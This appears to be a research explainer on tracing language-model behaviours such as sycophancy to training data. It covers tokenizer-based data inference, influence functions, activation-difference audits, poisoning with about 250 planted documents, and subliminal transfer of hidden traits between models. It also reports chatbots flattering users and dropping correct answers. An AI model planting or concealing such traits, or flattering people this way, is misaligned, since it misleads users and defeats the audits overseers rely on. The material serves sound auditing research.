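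50α + 10(1 − α) ≥ 5α + 60(1 − α), so α ≥ 52.6%

If two spaces came next, they must have been more frequent than "in":

5α + 60(1 − α) ≥ 40α + 20(1 − α), so α ≤ 53.3%

Two merges have narrowed the possible range for English's share to less than one percentage point. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, and investigators have to estimate the counts from their own samples of each category, so the inequalities may contradict one another slightly. Hayase and colleagues therefore find the mixture that violates them least.

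The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guesses. The error was higher, about 1.3 points, with five kinds of mostly English data, such as books, web pages and code, because these share much of their vocabulary. The error also depends heavily on how well the sample text used to estimate the counts matches the training data. With ten languages, it rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when the researchers estimated the counts from Wikipedia but the tokenizers had learned from general web text.

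A 2024 study estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English and that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code. The same method would work on any newer tokenizer with a public merge list, and it can give proportions that the European summaries leave out.

The estimates describe the tokenizer's data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, while Hayase and colleagues estimated 23% for the tokenizer. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Some developers reuse another model's tokenizer, which contains no information about their own data. Llama 3's tokenizer starts with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, so only the later merges reflect Meta's choices.

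Investigators also need to choose the categories in advance and have sample text for each. Languages suit the method because their letter patterns differ greatly. Flattering and blunt English use nearly the same pairs of letters, so a merge list would probably reveal very little about sycophancy.

### Selecting data that explains a change in parameters

Downloadable models contain much more information than a tokenizer does. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compare the parameters before and after fine-tuning, θ₀ and θ₁, and look for public texts that would have produced the same change. Training on an example z moves the parameters roughly along −∇L(z), so they look for a set of examples S that maximises

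Σ −∇L(z) · (θ₁ − θ₀), over every z in S

The fine-tuned model first labels a large pool of public texts. The method then adds texts one at a time, choosing each so that the combined gradient update from the selected texts aligns with the actual change in parameters during fine-tuning. Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores would select many near-duplicates. To save computation, the method uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses them, as TRAK does. Because gradients change during training, it also creates artificial checkpoints by blending the parameters from before and after fine-tuning.

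One test used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories, and looked for substitutes for those articles among Wikipedia passages. A new model trained on 1,000 selected passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random passages and 88% for the real articles. Even random passages did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, because the fine-tuned model's labels pass on much of what it learned. Results were weaker for film reviews, with 64% for selected passages, 55% for random ones and 81% for the real reviews.

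The selected texts were only slightly more similar to the real data than random passages were. Their distance in meaning from the real data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for the random passages and, in a separate check, 0.685 for a set made entirely of real examples. So the method finds data that teaches a similar skill rather than the data the developer used. It came closer to recovering the real examples when they were in the pool it selected from.

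The selected texts give an investigator a substitute corpus fitted to one particular change in a model. If they were full of praise, the investigator could test flattery as a plausible cause of that change. But Morris and colleagues tried only topic classification, film reviews and general web text, with 10,000 short training examples each time. A trait that developers introduced through rewards might not resemble any set of texts in the pool.

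### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to get at the concept without searching for documents. Researchers run the same unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning and average the difference at each of the first few tokens:

d_j = average over texts x of [a_after(x, j) − a_before(x, j)]

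Here a(x, j) is the activation at token j of text x. After narrow fine-tuning, the differences point towards the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text has nothing to do with it. If researchers steer the model by adding an enlarged d_j, it writes text similar in content and format to the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking might write about cakes when asked about something else.

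An auditing agent given these results identified the subject significantly better than agents that could only question the models. The tests covered models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including some with emergent misalignment. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, which suggests that they come from overfitting to a single subject.

Diluting the training data with unrelated text doesn't hinder every tool. It had no consistent effect on the activation oracle that Szablewski and colleagues tested, although the oracle usually failed when the quirk was part of ordinary preference training. Commercial post-training covers many subjects at once, so these methods would probably work less well on a real chatbot than on narrowly fine-tuned models.

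In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model to describe how fine-tuning has changed it. They fine-tune many copies of a model, each with a known change, and write a description of each change. Then they train one adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works with any of the copies, so that each copy gives the matching description when asked what it has learned. Finally, they attach the adapter to a new copy whose change was not used to train the adapter.

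In two trials, models described hidden behaviours and summarised facts they had learned. Goel and colleagues present these trials as proofs of concept, which used artificial changes for which they knew the right answer. An investigator studying a real chatbot would have to check each description, because an adapter trained on a few kinds of change might describe an unfamiliar change as one of those kinds. Natural language autoencoders, which also put a model's internal state into words, can give false descriptions too.

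Some evidence suggests that models are good at describing their own internal features. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B's own descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference labels, compared with 70 for a Qwen model of the same size. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. The descriptions cover what activates a feature, but they don't identify the training text that produced it.

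### Which methods reach pretraining

The methods differ in what an investigator needs and in how far back they can look:

| Method | What the investigator needs | Evidence about pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, similar texts from outside the data, and ideally a close reference model | Yes, but weak for a single document seen once |
| Random markers | Markers planted before the developer collected the data | Yes, for the marked text |
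| Tokenizer merges | The merge list and samples of each category | Broad proportions, if the tokenizer's data resembles the model's |
| Data selection from parameters | Parameters from before and after fine-tuning | Not as tested |
| Activation differences and trained descriptions | Both versions of the model, and an adapter for trained descriptions | No, only what changed between the versions |

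The methods that come closest to naming a concept compare a model before and after training, but for pretraining this comparison doesn't isolate individual concepts. A model's parameters are random before pretraining, so the difference includes everything it has learned, from grammar to chemistry. If a developer released checkpoints from pretraining, investigators could compare two of them, but the training between them would still cover a huge range of subjects.

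Merullo and colleagues used a model's representations to estimate how often names appeared in its pretraining data. This method covers only the names and facts that an investigator thinks to ask about.

Many developers release both a base model and a chat version, so researchers can compare a model before and after all of its post-training. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison could help explain why chatbots give up a correct answer when a user objects, but would explain little of their shift towards a claim in the question, which base models already show. Users of a closed chatbot can't make this comparison because they don't have either version's parameters.

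## How can the undocumented data make an attribution wrong?

Undocumented training data can make an attribution wrong even if the calculations on the documented data are correct. Investigators can often still rank the examples they have, but they can't tell whether the top ones were the main cause. Undocumented data can make a documented concept look several times more important than it is. A few hundred undocumented documents can be enough to change a behaviour. Attributions could still be wrong if all the text were published, because a model can pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it.

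### Which parts of the formula need the missing data

The influence of a training example z on a behaviour B is

−∇B · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For a downloadable model, an investigator can calculate both gradients for any documented example. ∇B requires only the parameters and some test prompts, and ∇L(z) requires the parameters and the example. But in the standard derivation, which *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) sets out, the curvature H comes from the average loss over the whole training set. If the documented share of the examples is p, then

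H = p H_doc + (1 − p) H_hid

and the investigator can calculate only H_doc.

Using H_doc in place of H can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, and flattery rises by 1 for each unit increase in either. The documented half of the data has a curvature of 1 along both parameters. The undocumented half has a curvature of 5 along the first and 1 along the second, so the average curvatures over all the data are 3 and 1.

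| Documented example | Gradient of its loss | Score with documented curvature | Score with full curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a business plan | (−1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Wedding speech | (0, −0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The praise affects the first parameter, which the hidden data constrains more tightly, so the praise's true score is lower than the speech's.

A ranking may change little if the examples used to estimate the curvature resemble the rest of the training data. *Test of Time* (2025) estimated the curvature for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 10,000 documents spread evenly across the corpus, and cites earlier evidence that scores from such subsets stay highly correlated. This shortcut depends on the subset being a random sample, as *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale* (2025) states. The documented part of a model's data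 is rarely a random sample. For example, a developer might publish all of its fine-tuning data and none of its web text.

Even so, rankings within one documented stage can be useful. Kowal and colleagues ranked fine-tuning examples for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data nobody outside Alibaba and Meta can read, and removing the top-ranked examples weakened the unwanted traits. Tracing a fine-tuned model's behaviour back to pretraining is harder. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) estimates the curvature once from the pretraining data and again from the fine-tuning data, and its largest test model was chosen partly because both datasets were public.

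The size of an effect also depends on n, the number of training examples, since removing one example changes B by about 1/n times its score. If a score is 1,000 and the model trained on a million examples, removing the example lowers B by about 0.001. If the model trained on a billion, the change is a thousand times smaller. A wrong n rescales every estimated effect equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

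Undocumented data can make a claim about a behaviour's main cause wrong. The highest-scoring documented example could rank ten-thousandth among all the training examples, and no calculation on the documented examples alone would reveal this. Biderman and colleagues note that later data has more influence, so an undocumented final training stage could matter more than its size suggests.

In principle, the documented scores can reveal a hidden cause if training reached the minimum that the derivation assumes. At that minimum, the loss gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so their scores do too. If the documented examples have a total flattery score of −40, the hidden ones must have a total of +40, so some of them make the model more flattering. But developers usually stop before the minimum and train in stages with different losses, so for most models a non-zero total is only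 weak evidence of a hidden cause.

A more direct remedy is to train a second model on the documented data alone. If the original model abandons its answer after 60% of objections and the second after 50%, the undocumented data accounts for about 10 percentage points. Nobody needs to read the undocumented data to make this estimate. The comparison does require the developer's training procedure, or something close to it, and enough training runs to rule out chance. Some of the 10 points may come from the original model having more training data, rather than from what the undocumented data contains.

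### How a hidden concept inflates a correlation

Studies that correlate a concept's frequency with a behaviour are open to a separate error. Suppose an investigator compares many models. For each one, x is the number of flattering posts per 10,000 documents in the published pretraining text, and B is the percentage of objections to which the model gives way. The models also learned from h, the number of flattering answers per 10,000 in their undisclosed fine-tuning data. Suppose that, apart from random variation,

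B = bx + gh

h = dx

Here b is the true effect of the documented posts, g is the effect of the hidden answers, and d is how much h rises with x. Perhaps developers who are careless about forum posts are also careless about fine-tuning data. The investigator can't see h, and substituting the second equation into the first gives

B = (b + gd)x

With b = 0.5, g = 2 and d = 0.8, the estimate is 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1. This is more than four times the true effect of 0.5, and the extra 1.6 points come from the hidden answers. Adding more models doesn't help, because the estimate converges on 2.1. If d were −0.25, the estimate would be zero and the investigator would miss a real effect.

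A sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. The investigator knows only the 2.1, so the true effect is 2.1 − gd for whatever values of g and d seem plausible:

| Effect of the hidden concept (g) | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

If g is between 0 and 2 and d is between 0 and 0.8, the true effect is between 0.5 and 2.1. These bounds are only as good as the limits on g and d. Fully open models could suggest a range for d, since researchers can measure both concepts in their training data, and fine-tuning experiments could suggest a range for g. But a few open projects may not be representative of commercial developers. In a retraining test, researchers avoid the problem by deciding at random how much of the documented concept each model gets, which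 makes d zero on average.

### How little hidden data it takes

A high percentage of documented data doesn't make an attribution safe, because a few hundred documents in the undocumented part can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents changed how models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters responded to a particular phrase. The number needed hardly depended on the size of the model or its training set. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

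That model trained on about 260 billion tokens. If a developer had documented 99% of them, the remaining 1% could have held about 6,000 such sets of documents. In a larger corpus, 1% could hold even more.

Random samples don't rule out a cause this small either. If a concept appears in a fraction f of the documents, a random sample of N documents misses it entirely with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple upper bound:

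f < 3/N, approximately

Someone who reads 3,000 random documents and finds no flattery can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contains any. In a corpus of 3 billion documents, up to 3 million could still contain flattery.

Broad traits may need many more than 250 documents. Little other training text affects how a model responds to a rare phrase, but a great deal of ordinary conversation counteracts text that teaches it to flatter. The result therefore shows that knowing what percentage of the data is undocumented can't rule out tiny hidden causes, but it doesn't show that such causes are common.

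### A trait in a list of numbers

An inventory of concepts would miss some causes of a model's behaviour even if the developer published every document. For example, Cloud and colleagues passed a preference for owls from one model to another through plain numbers, an effect they call subliminal learning. The "teacher" model writes the numbers under a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that tells it to love owls, and the "student" trains on them without that prompt. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical request, which lists a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and asks for up to ten more.

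Concept labels for such data wouldn't include owls. A model built around labelled concepts, such as Steerling-8B, might not expose the trait either, because the trait could pass through the model's unnamed units or the residual.

The theoretical argument requires the teacher and the student to start from the same parameters. Let t be the change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher. On an unrelated prompt, t changes the model's outputs by about Jt, where J is a table of how each output changes with each parameter. The student still gives the old outputs, so it has to close a gap of Jt. If its loss is the squared size of the gap, one small training step changes its parameters by

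s = αJᵀ(Jt)

where α is a positive step size. Multiplying by t shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

t · s = α|Jt|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change t, and it goes partly along t whenever t affects these outputs at all. If t came from a training step that made the teacher express a preference for owls, moving along t makes the student express that preference a little more too, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, its outputs depend on them through a different table, so the two factors no longer form a square and the result can have either sign.

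*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the first training step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the later steps in a small image classifier. The teacher model learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which stood for no digit, on pictures of random noise. It still recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training steps lined up only very slightly with the direction that improves digit recognition, but they did so 78% of the time. When the researchers removed the part of each step that lay in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

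In language models, much of the transferred trait seems to be a single concept direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how the teacher's system prompt shifted its activations and found that the student learned a similar shift. Removing the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Preferences that the researchers couldn't produce by steering, such as a liking for raccoons or giraffes, didn't transfer either.

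*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that unrelated data can also pass on skill at counting letters. The best steering direction raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, but the strongest subliminal transfer reached 59.8%, so a single direction probably doesn't explain all of the transfer.

### The same data with different training

A dataset's hidden effect also depends on how developers train on it. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when the researchers updated all its parameters, but 87% when they trained only a very small adapter.

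Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect by updating all the parameters of Pythia 160M. Their result makes an earlier conclusion look too strong. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect exists only because researchers use LoRA adapters. But Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the prompt. One of their student models, fine-tuned under a ChatGPT system prompt, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. An investigator who tested only the default prompt would have missed the effect.

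### When a hidden trait crosses between models

The need for a shared base model is less strict than the early results suggested. Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that differed from them in various ways, and compared each student with controls trained on neutral numbers. The table shows how many runs beat every control and, among those runs, the median increase in the target animal's probability.

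| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between families therefore happens but is usually weak, and the medians overstate it because they leave out the unsuccessful runs. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Blank and colleagues' results help explain why transfer is weak. Steering OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait. Sharing a base model does not guarantee transfer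 either. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

Traits pass between model families more readily if the data is ordinary language. In their review of this research, Feng and colleagues describe teacher models that answered everyday requests, with any mention of the preferred subject filtered out. Later work found that subtle traces of the preference remained, which people and language models could often spot. A careful reader might therefore catch this kind of cause, though a keyword search would not.

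Selection can also plant a trait without anyone writing new text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a small OLMo model to score 740,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. With s as a system prompt to be extremely sycophantic, the score was

w = [log p(chosen | s) − log p(rejected | s)] − [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)]

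A pair has a high w when the sycophantic instructions make the model favour the chosen answer more than it otherwise would. The researchers kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs and trained five models on them, four of which were unrelated to the model that scored the pairs. This made the models more sycophantic than training on random pairs did. All the selected pairs came from the original dataset, so a reader trying to trace the sycophancy would need to know how the pairs were chosen.

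Sometimes the cause is in the scores used to train a model, not in any text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi trained a student model on its own answers, scored by a judge model with a hidden trait, and the student acquired the trait. The transfer stopped when they removed the differences between this judge's scores and another judge's. As with OpenAI's goblins, an investigator would need the scores to find the cause.

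### Finding what the labels miss

The most practical remedy is to record where synthetic data came from, including which model wrote, selected or scored it and what system prompt that model had. An investigator could then test that model, the teacher, for the trait, and would worry most if the teacher and the student shared a base model. Testing the teacher may not be enough, because Tang and colleagues found that some teachers with similar preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on where the preference appeared in the teachers' own training documents.

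If there are no such records, the dataset itself may reveal the trait. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt s that best explains a set of answers, by minimising

average of −log p(answer | prompt, s)

Their method first adjusts a list of numbers that stands in for the system prompt, then has the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. For number sequences from animal-loving teachers, the recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It often named the animal even when the data had failed to change the student. For the sycophantic preference pairs, the method usually recovered something recognisable within three attempts, but one of the prompts also contained a remark about carbohydrates. The researchers tested only datasets they had built to contain a hidden trait, and a real dataset could contain several.

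Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients of such data correlate with the direction that steered the teacher. A method like Concept Influence might therefore give number sequences a high score for owls even when a label would not link them to owls, although the signal in any one sequence is probably tiny. Someone who has the student from before and after fine-tuning can also examine how its parameters changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) does this to identify the trait without the training data.

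All of these methods identify possible causes of the behaviour. To test one, researchers can have a neutral copy of the teacher answer the same prompts, then train a second student on the new answers. This keeps the subject and format of the data the same, whereas deleting the data would not.

### Redundant and diffuse causes

Retraining tests have their own difficulty when part of a cause is out of reach. Suppose that both a model's documented data and its hidden data contain flattery. The table shows how often the model gives way to objections under two possible arrangements:

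| Flattery in the training data | If either source is enough | If the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Documented and hidden | 60% | 60% |
| Documented only | 60% | 45% |
| Hidden only | 60% | 45% |
| Neither | 45% | 45% |

The investigator can remove only the documented flattery. If either source alone is enough to cause the behaviour, removing the documented flattery changes nothing, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. If both sources are necessary, removing it causes a fall of 15 points, and the investigator could mistake it for the whole cause. Removing the hidden flattery would also have caused a 15-point fall, so the two effects add up to twice the total.

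Adding up influence scores doesn't establish whether the documented text can cause the behaviour by itself, because it assumes linear effects, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. A better check is to add the documented text, in several amounts, to the training data of an open model that has seen neither that text nor the undocumented data. This shows whether the text can cause the behaviour alone, but not how much it contributed to the behaviour of the original model.

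A cause can also be spread so thinly that no test on the documented part could detect it. Suppose 100,000 flattering documents together add 15 points, and the developer has published a tenth of them. If the effects add up, removing the published ones lowers the rate by 1.5 points. If identical training runs differ by a standard deviation of 2 points, the number of runs needed with and without those documents is roughly

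m = 2 × (2.8 × 2 / 1.5)² ≈ 28

where 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% false-positive rate. At the $35,000 that Tice and colleagues spent on one small model, 56 runs would cost almost $2 million. With access to all 100,000 documents, a few runs would be enough, because the effect would be more than seven times the standard deviation.

Null results, like the one from Konz and colleagues' test with snake images, therefore need careful interpretation. Investigators can report the largest effect their test could have missed, which is more informative than saying they found none.

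### Traits that fine-tuning only brings out

Documented fine-tuning data can also be credited with something that a model learned earlier, such as the harmful personas that Vetter and colleagues studied. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes 30% of answers malicious in a model whose pretraining included a lot of fiction about villains, but only 5% in a similar model pretrained without that fiction. A retraining test on the fine-tuning data would correctly show that the bad advice made the first model malicious, but not that the advice taught it what malice looks like or would do as much damage in other models.

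Tang and colleagues measured a similar interaction. They took Pythia models from 13 points in pretraining and used each one both to write number sequences and to learn from the others' sequences. Apart from a correction for how close together the two points were, the results fitted a simple product:

transfer ≈ teacher's ability to pass on the trait × student's ability to acquire it

This explained about 95% to 98% of the variation within each set of tests. Both abilities developed during pretraining, but not always together. A student from early in that range learned little, even from a teacher that strongly affected later students. An investigator who had every number sequence but no pretraining data would see only one of the two factors in the product.

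Investigators can address this by fine-tuning different models on the same data. If a public base model exists, they can first check how easily steering brings out the trait in it, then fine-tune it and several other models on the same examples. A large difference between the models would suggest that their earlier training played a part. To find out which pretraining text was responsible, researchers would still have to pretrain small models with and without the suspected text.

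### Which claims the documentation can support

The table applies when the model's parameters are public. A retraining test can strengthen a causal claim at any level where investigators have text to remove or replace.

| What the developer has documented | What an investigator can reasonably claim | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model represents the concept, and steering along it changes the behaviour | Which training data produced either |
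| Sources and broad categories | The model trained on a kind of data that may contain the concept | How common the concept was, or whether it had any effect |
| A random sample of the text | Roughly how common the concept was, with an upper bound if the sample has none | That the concept was absent, or that the main cause is in the sample |
| All the text from one stage | Roughly which of those examples had the most influence, and after a retraining test, what they added to that model | That the stage, or any concept in it, was the main cause overall |
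| All the text from every stage | How common each recognisable concept was, and which concepts are the best candidates | That a visible concept caused the behaviour, if rewards, selection rules or the sources of synthetic data are missing |
| All the text, with its order, the code, checkpoints, rewards and sources of synthetic data | After a retraining test, how much removing or replacing the concept changes the behaviour | That the concept was the only cause, or where a trait inherited from an undocumented teacher began |
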